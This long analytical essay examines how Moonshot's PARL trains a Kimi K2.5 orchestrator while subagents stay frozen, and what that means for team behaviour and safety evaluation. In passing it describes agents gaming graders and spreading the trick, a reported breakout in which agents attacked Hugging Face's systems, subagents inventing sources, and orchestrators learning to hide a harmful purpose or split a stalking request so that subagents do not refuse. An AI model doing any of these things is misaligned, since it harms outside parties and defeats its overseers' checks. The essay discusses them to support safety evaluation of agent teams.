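Using these scores to judge PARL has a more basic problem. Moonshot released one post-trained K2.5 checkpoint, so the single agent and the orchestrator probably had the same weights. If so, PARL was used to train both, and the comparison measures the effect of turning on the swarm, not of training the orchestrator.

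Separating these effects would take three runs at the same computational budget:

1. the model from before PARL, working alone
2. the same model with the delegation tools and a prompt telling it to delegate
3. the model from after PARL, with those tools and that prompt

Comparing the first two runs would measure what a team adds, and comparing the last two would measure what the training adds. Moonshot does not report the second run or any other test of a K2.5 orchestrator that was only prompted to delegate.

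Other experiments suggest that the second run could do well. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that creates subagents by prompting alone. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, it solved 80.0% of GAIA's tasks. The same model solved 49.1% as a simple single agent and 66.1% in OpenHands, a more developed agent framework. The step limits were comparable, at up to ten subagent runs of 50 steps each for the team and 500 steps for a single agent, but the team cost $0.79 per task and the simple agent $0.07. A large gain in accuracy is therefore possible without training the orchestrator, though it may take much more computation.

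Comparisons of trained and untrained orchestrators in smaller systems have had mixed results. Training considerably improved AgentFlow's planner and POrchestra's orchestrator, though POrchestra's training also used imitation. Wu and colleagues saw no gain from training only the orchestrator. AgentFlow and POrchestra started from small models with no earlier orchestration training, while Wu and colleagues started from a much larger model that had already learned from examples. PARL might likewise add less to a model that already delegates competently, but how well K2.5 delegated before PARL is unknown.

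### Independent tests of the Kimi models

*SwarmBench* provides the most useful outside measurement of K2.5. It contains 400 samples across eight tasks. Every orchestrator uses the same harness and chooses subagents from the same six models. The orchestrator cannot use ordinary tools or answer alone, and the harness hides part of the task from it, which reduces the influence of its own knowledge.

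The table shows five of the ten orchestrators on five of the tasks. Root cause analysis means using a computer system's logs and measurements to find why it failed. In the treasure hunt, subagents in two roles search an unknown map for keys and chests.

| Orchestrator | Batch download | Many documents | Wide search | Root cause | Treasure hunt | Average, all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
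| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 46.9 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.1 | 29.5 | 35.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 40.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 40.4 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 22.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 32.8 |

K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten models on average, slightly behind Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worst on the kinds of task that Moonshot says it trained for, including wide search, bulk downloads and long documents. It ranked second to GPT-5.4 on root cause analysis and the treasure hunt, but every model scored low on both, and with about 50 samples per task, a difference of a few points may come from only two or three samples.

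These results suggest that K2.5's training with PARL did not produce a general orchestration skill strong enough to show up regardless of conditions. They don't show that PARL failed, because the rankings mix orchestration skill with general ability, and the harness prevents K2.5 from working as it did in training, where it could search for itself and delegate to subagents from its own model family.

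SwarmBench offers another estimate of what an untrained team can add. Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8% alone and 33.1% as an orchestrator, and no model in the pool averaged more than 24.4% alone. K2.5 scored 32.8%, no better than Haiku, though Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it trained Haiku to coordinate agents.

There is much less evidence about K2.6. *Multi-Agent 实测*, published in July 2026 by the Chinese technology news site Leiphone, reports a hands-on test in which K2.6 had to build an imitation of macOS that runs in a browser. The model planned the work, assigned parts of it to agents, had three reviewers criticise the result, and produced a working prototype in 53 minutes. The journalist's prompt required several agents and prescribed the cycle of planning, development, criticism and revision, so the test can't show whether K2.6 would have chosen that arrangement. Leiphone tried only one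 task and didn't run a single agent on it for comparison. Nobody outside Moonshot appears to have published a controlled test of the K2.6 or K3 swarm.

Overall scores can't show which of the orchestrator's decisions improved, so each of the five needs its own evidence.

### When to create a subagent

PARL directly trains the orchestrator's decision to delegate, using the r_parallel reward early in training and the outcome reward throughout. Parallelism rose during training, which is good evidence that the orchestrator came to delegate more. K2.5's high parallelism in SwarmBench suggests that this tendency carries over to another harness, although Qwen3.5's parallelism was also high.

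An orchestrator can learn to delegate more often without learning when to delegate. One that created 12 subagents for every request, even simple ones, would score very well on parallelism. To test its judgement, an experimenter would need a mix of tasks, some better suited to teams and some to single agents, and would check whether the orchestrator delegated only the tasks that suit teams. Moonshot hasn't published such a test. SwarmBench and AOrchestra can't provide one because their orchestrators have to delegate.

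In a Moonshot demonstration, the user asks K2.5 to analyse 32 videos, about 24 hours of a video game, and build a web page from them. The orchestrator sensibly creates one subagent per video. But its visible reasoning cites a rule in an instruction file to use parallel subagents for videos of 25 megabytes or more, so the decision to delegate came at least partly from that rule.

Later in the same run, the orchestrator creates nine more subagents to extract short clips from the videos. The published brief for one of them contains the source file, the start time, the length and the complete command to run. The orchestrator had already done nearly all the work and could probably have run the command itself. Because the clip came out correctly, creating a subagent did no harm, and an outcome reward would not discourage the orchestrator from doing it again.

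Zhang found no method in his collection that assigns credit for deciding not to create a subagent. PARL can still reward that decision when other rollouts on the same task delegate and score lower, but only through the score of the whole rollout.

### Whom to give the work

Moonshot's orchestrator chooses subagents mostly by role, not by strength or price, because they all run on the same model. It creates a "fact checker" or a "physics researcher" by writing a system prompt, and it can send later tasks to a subagent it has already named. The outcome reward and r_finish are the only rewards that train these choices. Moonshot's word cloud of the roles shows that the orchestrator uses many different names, but not that a "physics researcher" does physics better than a subagent with a plainer name.

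The evidence is stronger in systems with distinct options. AgentFlow's planner, trained with only the outcome reward, moved most of its medical searches from Google to Wikipedia. Puppeteer's orchestrator only chooses the next agent, so training acts directly on that choice. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) also trains this choice, using a method called IAPO that keeps the workers fixed.

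Training can also make the choice of subagent worse. Zhang describes a failure in which the orchestrator sends nearly everything to one subagent that happened to do slightly better than the others. As the orchestrator picks that subagent more often, it learns less about the alternatives. Zhang found no general remedy.

Letting an orchestrator choose between subagent models can also make the team less accurate than using one model throughout, as AOrchestra shows in an experiment without reinforcement learning. With a mixed pool of models, its orchestrator solved 72.1% of GAIA tasks at $0.70 per task. Ruan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of the orchestrator's runs and rewrite its prompt over five rounds, which raised the score to 75.2% and lowered the cost to $0.57. Using Gemini 3 Flash for every subtask was still more accurate, at 80.0% for $0.79.

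### What to put in the brief

The orchestrator writes every token of its briefs, so the outcome reward can change how it words them. PARL has no reward for a clear or complete brief, although r_finish favours assignments that a subagent can complete, at least early in training. A brief that omits the year, for example, loses reward only if the omission leads to a worse final answer or an unfinished subtask.

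In AOrchestra, a brief specifies the subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. The orchestrator can only delegate with a brief or finish with an answer. After each subagent run, another language model reviews the record and summarises the important points.

Ruan and colleagues tested the context field on 50 GAIA tasks, keeping the subagent's model, tools and system prompt the same. They compared passing no context, the orchestrator's entire history, and only the context the orchestrator had selected.

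| Context in the brief | Easy | Medium | Hard | Reported average | Average implied by the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 81.5% | 75.0% | 86% | 84% |
| Entire history | 94.7% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 84% | 84% |
| Selected by the orchestrator | 100% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 96% | 92% |

The reported averages don't match the scores by level. The scores by level fit a split of 19 easy, 27 medium and 4 hard tasks, which gives 42 correct answers out of 50 with no context, 42 with the entire history and 46 with selected context. Selected context is then ahead by four tasks, not the five or six implied by the reported averages. An advantage is plausible, since a subagent without context lacks earlier findings and one with the entire history has to sort through irrelevant material, but a difference of four tasks is small enough that the result remains tentative.

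This experiment is about what makes a good brief, not whether training improves one. To test that, Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 orchestration runs by Gemini 3 Flash. This is supervised learning, so the model imitates recorded decisions instead of learning from rewards. With Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent, Qwen3-8B's GAIA score rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, solving 19 more of the 165 tasks.

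Better briefs may account for part of that gain, but part may also come from trying more often. The fine-tuned orchestrator made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Ruan and colleagues don't compare the two orchestrators with the same number of attempts, which would help separate these explanations. They suggest that others could train the orchestrator with GRPO but don't do so themselves.

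Reinforcement learning has clearly improved the form of briefs and plans. The completeness reward in *E³-Orch* made far more plans executable, and OPOD used subagents' requests for help to teach an orchestrator what it should have supplied. Evidence that outcome rewards alone improve the content is weaker. When Wu and colleagues trained only the orchestrator, the share of helpful reports stayed almost the same, though harmful reports became slightly less common. Either the briefs barely improved, or the frozen subagents could not make much use of better ones.

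### How to combine the reports

The orchestrator combines the subagents' reports shortly before it gives the final answer, so the outcome reward is more informative about this step than about most of its other decisions. If one report gives revenue of $4.1 billion and another gives $3.8 billion, the orchestrator's choice determines whether that figure in the answer is correct. Over many rollouts, the orchestrator can learn from the outcome reward to prefer the company's own filing or to check which financial year each figure covers.

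The orchestrator can learn to choose between conflicting figures only when the subagents' reports contain enough information to tell good figures from bad ones. If two reports name respectable sources and neither gives the year, the orchestrator can do little better than guess. Training can teach it to favour whichever source is usually right. Training can also teach it to ask for the year in its next brief, but that changes how it writes briefs, which is a separate decision from choosing between figures.

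The available tests suggest that combining subagents' results is difficult for current orchestrators. In *SwarmBench*, a language model judged orchestrators on how they divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Scores for combining results were the lowest overall and dropped most sharply on wide search and long-form writing. K2.5's wide-search score was the second lowest of the ten, but that score also depends on how it divided the work and on what its subagents found.

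Xu and colleagues found that an untrained team got worse with ten subagents while their trained team kept improving. The lead agent may have learned to handle conflicting reports, but they trained the subagents too, so the reports may also have become easier to combine. K2.5's gain on WideSearch is similarly ambiguous, since the swarm could have filled in more cells by searching more, without getting better at merging the results.

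An experimenter could test directly whether training changes how the orchestrator reads and combines the subagents' work by saving a set of reports, giving them to the orchestrator before and after training, and comparing the answers. Any difference would come from the orchestrator, since the reports would be identical. The test would take little compute because the subagents would not have to run again. Moonshot doesn't report this test.

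Zhang proposes training how the orchestrator combines reports more directly, by rewarding a combined result that keeps the key fact needed for the next step. He also warns that the orchestrator could appear to make progress by copying reports into its own record without learning anything. Both methods he lists for combining reports have a language model summarize them, and he found no method that explicitly tracks how uncertain each report is.

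### When to stop

An orchestrator stops when it writes a final answer instead of another tool call. Both are sequences of tokens, so the outcome reward already affects this choice. An orchestrator that keeps searching until it reaches a limit on critical steps may never answer, so training can teach it to finish in time.

PARL gives the orchestrator little incentive to finish before the step limit. Suppose the limit is 50 critical steps, and an answer has a 95% chance of being correct after 20 steps and a 96% chance after 45. The longer run has the higher expected outcome reward, because that reward doesn't account for the extra 25 steps. In AgentFlow, a frozen verifier decides whether the system has enough information, so reward-based training doesn't apply to that decision.

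Zhang found that, as of 4 May 2026, no method explicitly trained stopping, meaning that none made it a training target. He says such a method would need a stop action and a reward that weighs the expected benefit of another step against its cost.

IAPO has both. At each turn, its orchestrator chooses a worker and the earlier outputs which that worker will read, or it stops. Liu and Xiong train it to maximise

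J = E[ R − λ · Σ c_j ]

where R is the task reward between 0 and 1, c_j is the cost of each call to worker j, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the current answer has an expected reward of 0.70, another call would raise this to 0.78, and a third would raise it to 0.80. If each call costs 0.05 after multiplying by λ, the second call is worth making because it gains 0.08. The third gains only 0.02, so the orchestrator should stop before it. Unlike PARL, IAPO gives stopping early a reward of its own whenever further calls aren't worth their cost.

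Liu and Xiong tested IAPO on long-input versions of five mathematics, reading and programming benchmarks, using the same 7-billion-parameter worker model for every system. IAPO matched the accuracy of the strongest of 15 published systems with fewer tokens. Stopping at the right time would save tokens, but so would better choices of workers and inputs, and the overall comparison doesn't separate these effects. The orchestrator makes a limited number of calls in sequence, so the result may not apply to a swarm with hundreds of parallel subagents.

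*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a small, separate controller to decide when the team should stop. Its method, LAMaS, first trains an orchestrator to arrange the agents' work. It then freezes the orchestrator, runs it on the training tasks and trains the controller on records of those runs. Each time an agent finishes, the controller predicts whether stopping now would be better than running everything that remains. Its inputs include how much of the work is complete, how closely the answers agree and a compressed representation of the question, which helps it judge difficulty. The team learns to stop early without further changes to the orchestrator's policy.

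Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on stopping in AOrchestra, where the orchestrator learned to make more attempts. This raised its score on GAIA but nearly doubled the cost. When an orchestrator should stop depends on how much the developer is willing to pay, which an outcome reward does not reflect.

### Decisions that work only in combination

The five decisions also affect one another, so they are hard to improve separately. Suppose an orchestrator can send a checker to verify the other subagents' figures, and can let the agent that writes the answer read all the earlier outputs. On a 100-point scale, sending the checker alone lowers the score by 5 points. Letting the writer read everything, without a checker, also lowers it by 5, because the extra text is distracting. If the orchestrator does both, the writer corrects its errors, which adds 20 points and leaves the score 10 points higher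 overall.

Suppose the orchestrator makes each choice independently 20% of the time. Doubling the frequency of only one choice lowers the average score by 0.2 points, because the orchestrator seldom makes the other choice in the same run. Doubling both frequencies raises the average by 0.4 points. Ordinary policy-gradient training would make both choices less common, because it evaluates each one given how often the orchestrator currently makes the other.

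IAPO includes these combined effects in its objective. For a proposed new policy, it estimates the improvement as

E[ Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) G_t + Σ_{s<t} (ρ_s − 1)(ρ_t − 1) G_t ]

where ρ_t is the new probability of decision t divided by the old one, as in Moonshot's objective, and G_t is the reward from that decision onward, including the cost of later calls. The first sum treats the decisions separately and comes to −0.4 in the example. The second covers pairs of decisions and comes to +0.8, giving the correct total of +0.4. IAPO then checks the proposed policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the improvement is above zero.

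Liu and Xiong report that removing the pair term lowered accuracy by 7 to 17 points on the two programming benchmarks. This suggests that treating decisions separately can lower accuracy substantially, at least in their setting. PARL uses the ordinary objective, so it may miss some useful combinations of decisions, although it can still learn them through repeated small updates if one of the choices becomes common for another reason. The auxiliary reward for creating subagents could make that choice common, giving the orchestrator enough reports to learn how to combine them.

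The table separates direct training from training through the outcome alone, and lists the evidence that each decision has changed.

| Decision | In PARL | In other systems | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to create a subagent | Trained directly by r_parallel at first, then only through the outcome | ParaManager directly rewards parallel calls | Strong for delegating more often; no evidence for better judgement about when |
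| Whom to give the work | Trained mainly through the outcome | Puppeteer and IAPO train the choice directly | Strong for AgentFlow's choice of tools; no separate evidence for K2.5 |
| What to put in the brief | Trained through the outcome, with some early influence from r_finish | *E³-Orch* rewards executable plans, and OPOD trains on hints | Strong for executable plans; weak for better content from outcome rewards alone |
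| How to combine reports | Trained only through the outcome | Mostly trained through the outcome | Weak, because no test holds the reports fixed |
| When to stop | Trained only through the outcome, within a step limit | IAPO trains it directly, and LAMaS trains a separate controller | Indirect for IAPO, which uses fewer tokens; no evidence for K2.5 |

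## Subagent conduct that the training reaches only indirectly

Freezing a subagent's weights fixes how it responds to any given brief, but the orchestrator writes the briefs, and these change throughout training. A subagent's overall conduct can therefore change a good deal even though its weights stay the same.

### The same subagent with different briefs

The percentages in this example are invented. A subagent sometimes reports a figure it hasn't checked. It does this on 2% of careful briefs, which tell it what to check, and on 10% of terse ones. Before training, 20% of the orchestrator's briefs are terse, and after training 80% are.

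| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of terse briefs | 20% | 80% |
| Cut corners per call | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Chance of at least one case in 30 independent calls | 67% | 93% |

The rate per call is an average over the two kinds of brief, so before training it is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. In general,

P(c) = Σ_b π_θ(b) · q(c | b)

where π_θ(b) is the probability that the orchestrator writes brief b, and q(c | b) is the probability that the subagent responds to that brief with conduct c. The orchestrator's weights θ don't appear in q, so training leaves q as it was, but P(c) still changes whenever π_θ does.

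The 30 briefs in one run probably resemble each other, so the calls are probably not fully independent. If every run had either 30 careful briefs or 30 terse ones, the chance of at least one case would still rise from 56% to 86%. The chance also depends on the number of subagents. At the original 3.6% per call, it is 31% for a run with 10 subagents and 97% for a run with 100. PARL increased parallelism during training, so it could have made such cases more common per run without changing the wording of the briefs.

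If training instead reduced the share of terse briefs to 5%, the rate per call would fall to 2.4%.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a frozen executor's results improved because its instructions did. The researchers trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. At each turn the agents bid for the right to act, and the winner writes an instruction in words for STEVE-1, a frozen controller that plays the game for the next 40 frames. When the agents kept their original bidding but used the trained instruction-writing, the average reward rose from 15.4 to 27.2. The difference is just under two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. STEVE-1 is also much simpler than a language model with a browser.

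### What the reward has to detect

The outcome reward can correct a subagent's fault only by changing what the orchestrator does. The fault has to lower the score, and the orchestrator needs a way to avoid it, such as writing a different brief or checking the result. If the scorer doesn't detect the fault, the reward doesn't train the orchestrator to avoid it, and the share of briefs that provoke it can drift in either direction. A limit on the orchestrator's own tokens would raise that share if terse briefs tend to provoke the fault.

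If a subagent's fault raises the score, training favours the briefs that provoke it. Suppose a subagent finishes within its step limit 85% of the time when it checks its figures and 95% of the time when it cuts corners. If it cuts corners in 2% of calls with careful briefs and 10% with terse ones, it finishes 85.2% and 86.0% of its subtasks respectively. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take about 30,000 calls with each kind of brief, so the pressure is weak, but a long training run could include that many. This resembles reward hacking by the orchestrator itself but is milder, since the orchestrator only has to repeat wording that has scored well.

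### Skill and the accuracy of reports

Lack of skill is usually the easiest fault to detect from the outcome reward. *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes an experiment by the AI company Cohere that shows its effect. Without training any models, Cohere tested coding teams on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild 200 programs from their documentation and observable behaviour. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs pass. A lead agent running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.7% alone. It scored 63.6% with Sol workers helping only with research and planning, and 60.5% with workers running Luna, a much cheaper model.

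The lead could partly make up for the weaker workers by using more of them. Teams with two Luna workers scored 59.6%, and teams with 16 scored 61.8%. An orchestrator in training could discover this kind of remedy, because both the weakness and the improvement affect the score. But no brief it learns to write can give a subagent knowledge or abilities that neither of them has.

The Minecraft experiment offers another rough comparison, because training the choice of which agent acts, but not what each agent does, resembles training only an orchestrator. This setup scored 21.5, compared with 15.4 when neither was trained and 41.5 when both were. The gain of 6.1 is about one standard error. The test also combined checkpoints after training, so the agents had learned to bid alongside more skilled teammates than they had in the test.

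The accuracy of reports is harder to train. If a subagent reports the wrong revenue and it reaches the table, the score falls, so the orchestrator can learn to ask for sources or to have a second subagent check. But the scorer compares only the final figures with a reference and doesn't examine the subagent's account of how it found them. If a subagent takes the number of employees from an old blog post and says that it came from the annual report, the rollout still gets full marks as long as the number is right.

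A brief that requires a source for every figure could make this worse, because a subagent that has no source may invent one. A reward that depends only on the figures cannot discourage it from doing so.

Inaccuracy is also hard to detect when the scorer reads only a finished text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents published 936 studies over 12 weeks. When evaluation relied on the manuscripts alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their experimental code. One of the agents' laboratories set up its own journal, where running the code and data revealed flaws that text-only AI review had missed. These agents worked as peers, not under a trained orchestrator, but a reward model that grades an orchestrator's long report without opening the subagents' files is in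 the same position as a text-only reviewer.

The same agents also routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public. Good habits like this get no gradient in a frozen subagent either, and they depend on the brief. A subagent that normally mentions its doubts may leave them out if the orchestrator has learned to ask for a four-line report.

### Refusals and side effects

A subagent's refusals depend on its weights and on the brief. Moonshot's description of PARL doesn't discuss refusals, but a refusal leaves a subtask unfinished, which probably lowers the r_finish reward early in training and may reduce the outcome reward at any stage. Training would therefore favour briefs that the subagent accepts.

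Training can teach the orchestrator to word its briefs so that subagents refuse less often, which is sometimes an improvement. Suppose a subagent refuses to read a list of leaked passwords because the brief doesn't mention that the user is a security officer who needs to warn the affected staff. The orchestrator can learn to include the reason. But if the user wants to break into the accounts, the orchestrator can learn to avoid a refusal by hiding the reason. The outcome reward would favour both changes, because each lets the team complete a task it would otherwise have failed.

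A developer can prevent this by including harmful requests in training and scoring their completion as a failure, which would teach the orchestrator to decline them itself. The subagent's tendency to refuse would not change, and it would serve as a second safeguard only when the brief reveals enough for the subagent to recognize the harm.

Side effects are changes that a subagent makes outside the task, such as deleting a file, sending a message or overloading a website. They affect the outcome reward only when they interfere with the result. If two subagents overwrite each other's files and the final program doesn't run, the score falls, and the orchestrator can learn to give each one its own folder. But if a subagent deletes a file that the user wanted and the task didn't require, the score stays the same.

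The volume of requests can also be a side effect. In the company example, 12 subagents with a limit of 15 searches each make at most 180 searches. An orchestrator that has learned to use 100 subagents with the same limit could make 1,500. Each subagent stays within its own limit, but the website's owner has to deal with the combined traffic.

Side effects can also help the score. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the agents had coordinated to game the test. The incident shows that a team of agents trying to get a better score can harm an outside organisation, though it isn't evidence about frozen subagents. A reward for the test result alone would not penalize that harm. The dependable controls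 on side effects are outside the reward on the final answer: restricted permissions, isolated test environments, and a scorer that inspects the files and systems afterwards.

### Exchange between subagents

Moonshot's subagents cannot see each other's work, so information passes through the orchestrator. Other harnesses allow more exchange. In Cohere's experiment, all the agents shared one workspace, where any file one agent left could influence another.

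Even without any training, opening such a channel can change what a group achieves. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared directory and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent ones. The agents also reliably solved a task that none of them could solve alone. In another test, four agents produced a working classifier for handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution. But independent agents could do better when computation was limited or progress was hard to measure.

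Bad practices can spread through the same channels. The Indian Express describes a Google DeepMind study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and communicated through a message board, a shared knowledge base and direct messages. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to trick the grader without being told to, and the method spread to others through the knowledge base and the messages. Other agents, also without instructions, used the same channels to audit the false proofs, warn their peers, organise boycotts and propose fixes.

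How an outcome reward affects such exchanges depends on what it counts. If subagents share a wrong figure and the answer is worse as a result, an orchestrator can learn to keep them from communicating or to have them work from different sources. But if the reward had counted accepted proofs in the DeepMind study, runs in which the trick spread quickly would have scored best. An orchestrator trained on that score would probably learn to encourage sharing, and possibly to discourage the auditors, who reduced the number of accepted proofs.

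DeepMind's researchers argue against simply removing legitimate channels, because agents may then set up unmonitored ones. They recommend structured channels that people can audit. Keeping subagents separate, as Moonshot does, still has an advantage, because most of the exchange is then in the orchestrator's briefs and the subagents' reports. This holds only if the subagents share no files or accounts where they could leave messages.

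### When the agents learn to communicate

*Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a November 2026 Hugging Face experiment that trains the exchange between agents itself. Four agents share one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, but have separate contexts. Each agent receives only a whole number from 1 to 99 and its teammates' names. The agents must exchange messages to collect all the numbers and put them in order.

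All four agents run the policy being trained, which learns from a team reward. Over 75 updates, the team's success rate on the training task rose from 6.56% to 82.34%. The average number of tokens it generated per attempt fell by 37.4%, so the improvement didn't come just from sending more messages.

Ben Burtenshaw, one of the researchers, put the cost of repeating the experiment at about $20. The Hugging Face post *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost of roughly $50 for about five hours on two H200 processors. At either price, other researchers could easily check the result.

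The task requires communication because no agent starts with all four numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent with the same information. Hugging Face plans to compare teams with single agents at equal cost in later posts. The task comes from *s³*, where agents learn when to work alone, when to share findings and when to read messages. With twice as many agents as in training, the *s³* swarms solved more than 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest baseline. In tests of exploration, communication cut repeated work by nearly half.

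If the four Hugging Face agents had been frozen, an orchestrator could only have changed their instructions. It might have learned to tell each agent to send its number to everyone, wait for three replies and then sort the list. That might have helped a lot, but an agent that often ignored messages or sent them to the wrong teammate would have kept doing so. With training, the agents can both discover such a procedure and get better at following it.

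Credit for individual messages is rare even when every agent learns. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected, only two assign reward or credit to individual messages, and only one of these explicitly estimates what would have happened if the message had been different. The Hugging Face agents learned to communicate from a reward for the whole team, on a small task where a missing message usually means failure. A team reward may not be enough when a run contains thousands of messages, most of which hardly matter.

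### A subagent with one fragment of the task

When an orchestrator divides a task among subagents, each subagent may see too little of the task to judge whether it is harmful. Suppose a user wants to follow a woman without her noticing. The orchestrator asks one subagent when her office closes, another which bus line runs from there to her neighbourhood, and a third when the gym near her home is busiest. Each question is ordinary, and a subagent that refused to look up a gym's busiest hours would be useless. Only an agent that sees all three questions, or the user's request, has reason to stop.

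If a harmful request and a harmless one produce exactly the same brief b, the subagent refuses both with the same probability, q(refuse | b). Safety training can change that probability but cannot make it differ between the two requests, so better subagents would not solve this problem. To tell the requests apart, the subagent needs more context, and the orchestrator decides how much it gets.

People can exploit this division. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that someone can carry out a harmful task by splitting it between models, even when each model seems safe by itself. In their setting, a person, or a weaker model working for that person, divided the task. An orchestrator trained to divide tasks does so routinely, even without harmful intent.

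The outcome reward gives the orchestrator some reason to share context, because a subagent may do better work if it knows what the work is for. But the context that improves a search may be different from the context that reveals its purpose. For example, a subagent looking up bus lines needs the two addresses and the time of day, but knowing the reason for the journey would not help it find the right bus.

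The orchestrator is therefore mainly responsible for judging the whole task, since it sees the user's request and all the reports. It is also the model that training changes. If its reward measures only task completion, training may make it less likely to refuse, while the subagents keep their tendency to refuse but seldom have occasion to use it. Even the orchestrator can't judge a plan that a user has spread over separate conversations.

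Fragmentation affects ordinary work too. Cohere's workers saw only their own subtasks. In ProgramBench, each research worker ran the original program about seven times whatever the team's size, so a larger team gave the lead more information. Extra workers for writing and testing code brought no such benefit. Scores rose as their number went from two to four, then fell slightly, and Cohere found that adding workers to write the code only divided the plan into smaller pieces. An orchestrator can learn this pattern because finer splitting lowers the score. It gets no such signal when a split hides a task's purpose from the subagents but the result is still correct.

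### Which team failures the training can reach

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines records of failed runs by teams of language models and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: problems with the specification or design of the system, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The taxonomy doesn't distinguish trained orchestrators from frozen subagents, but one can still ask what an orchestrator could learn to do about each type of failure.

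| Type of failure | What the orchestrator can learn | What stays fixed in the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| An agent disobeys its task or role | To write clearer assignments | How often it ignores a clear one |
| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | To answer likely questions in the brief | Its tendency to guess |
| An agent withholds information | To request that information | What it leaves out when nobody asks |
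| An agent ignores another's input | To use the reports it receives | How well it uses the context it is given |
| An agent's actions don't match its reasoning | To act on its own reasoning | Its own mismatches, which a report may hide |
| The work ends too early | To send another brief | How soon it gives up |
| Checks are missing or wrong | To order a check | Its skill as a checker |

The first two types and the early endings usually damage the result, so the outcome reward can detect them. Withheld information and actions that don't match the reasoning are harder to detect, since a short, tidy report can look the same whether or not they occurred. Training can teach the orchestrator to order more checks, but a frozen checker that approves nearly everything adds little beyond an extra step.

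More recently, *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles, playing an online role-playing game where success takes more than 50 rounds of cooperation. The best of the four models tested completed 52.0% of the tasks. The recurring failures were communication breakdowns, confusion about roles and losing track of shared plans. An orchestrator could help considerably with the last two, because it can keep the plan in one context and restate each agent's role in every brief.

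Shu and colleagues also trace which actions caused which later ones, and calculate the share of the team's effort that contributed to the outcome. Such a measure could distinguish a team in which everyone helped from one in which a few agents did the work while the rest got in the way, which an outcome reward cannot do. It could also show whether an orchestrator's habits are making its frozen subagents less useful during training.

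### Two readings for safety

Training only the orchestrator makes a team easier to inspect in some ways. A developer can test the subagent before training, and the results for any particular brief will still apply afterwards because the subagent hasn't changed. If the tools and websites behave as before, any change in the subagents' conduct must come from the orchestrator's choices, and the most informative of these are written in the briefs. In the earlier token example, the orchestrator wrote only 900 of the 60,900 tokens in a rollout, so a reviewer could read everything the trained policy produced.

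Frozen subagents also limit how far a team can develop a private language. Agents that train together can come to share abbreviations that outsiders don't understand. An orchestrator with frozen subagents has to use wording they already respond to, which will mostly be ordinary language. The orchestrator could still learn odd phrases that happen to work, but the subagents wouldn't adapt to them.

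This reading fits Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's more general argument in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that gradient-based training gives developers strong control because it can adjust all of a model's weights directly towards the behaviour they reward. Under PARL, developers have that direct control only over the orchestrator. Their control over the subagents is indirect and limited to behaviour that affects the score, so the argument gives little reassurance about unscored side effects or false accounts of how a subagent found a figure.

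The less reassuring reading is that a team's conduct can change even when no subagent's weights do, and that tests of single models will miss the change. In the invented example, a test with the original mix of briefs would find the subagent cutting corners in 3.6% of calls. Repeating the test after training would give 3.6% again, because the subagent and the test briefs are the same. The actual rate would have risen to 8.4%, because the orchestrator now sends a different mix of briefs.

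Five Google DeepMind scientists, including Nenad Tomašev and Simon Osindero, make a broader version of this case, summarised in the Russian article *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026). They argue that the properties of individual agents don't reliably predict how a network of them will behave, and that developers should evaluate groups as well as single models. Their main concern is that general intelligence might emerge from many specialised systems working together, though they acknowledge that there is no convincing evidence of this yet. Their narrower claim about prediction has better support. DeepMind's 100 agents exchanged cheating methods, and Park and colleagues' teams solved a problem that only teams could solve. Both results depended on interaction, so tests of isolated agents would have missed them.

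The two readings suggest a practical compromise for the shift in briefs. Because the subagent is frozen, a developer can save the trained orchestrator's briefs, work out the new mix and apply the old test results to it. In the invented example, 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% gives the correct new rate of 8.4% without rerunning the subagent. Kinds of brief that the original tests didn't cover need new tests, but these can still be run on one subagent at a time. With co-training, the old results would lose their value as soon as the subagents changed.

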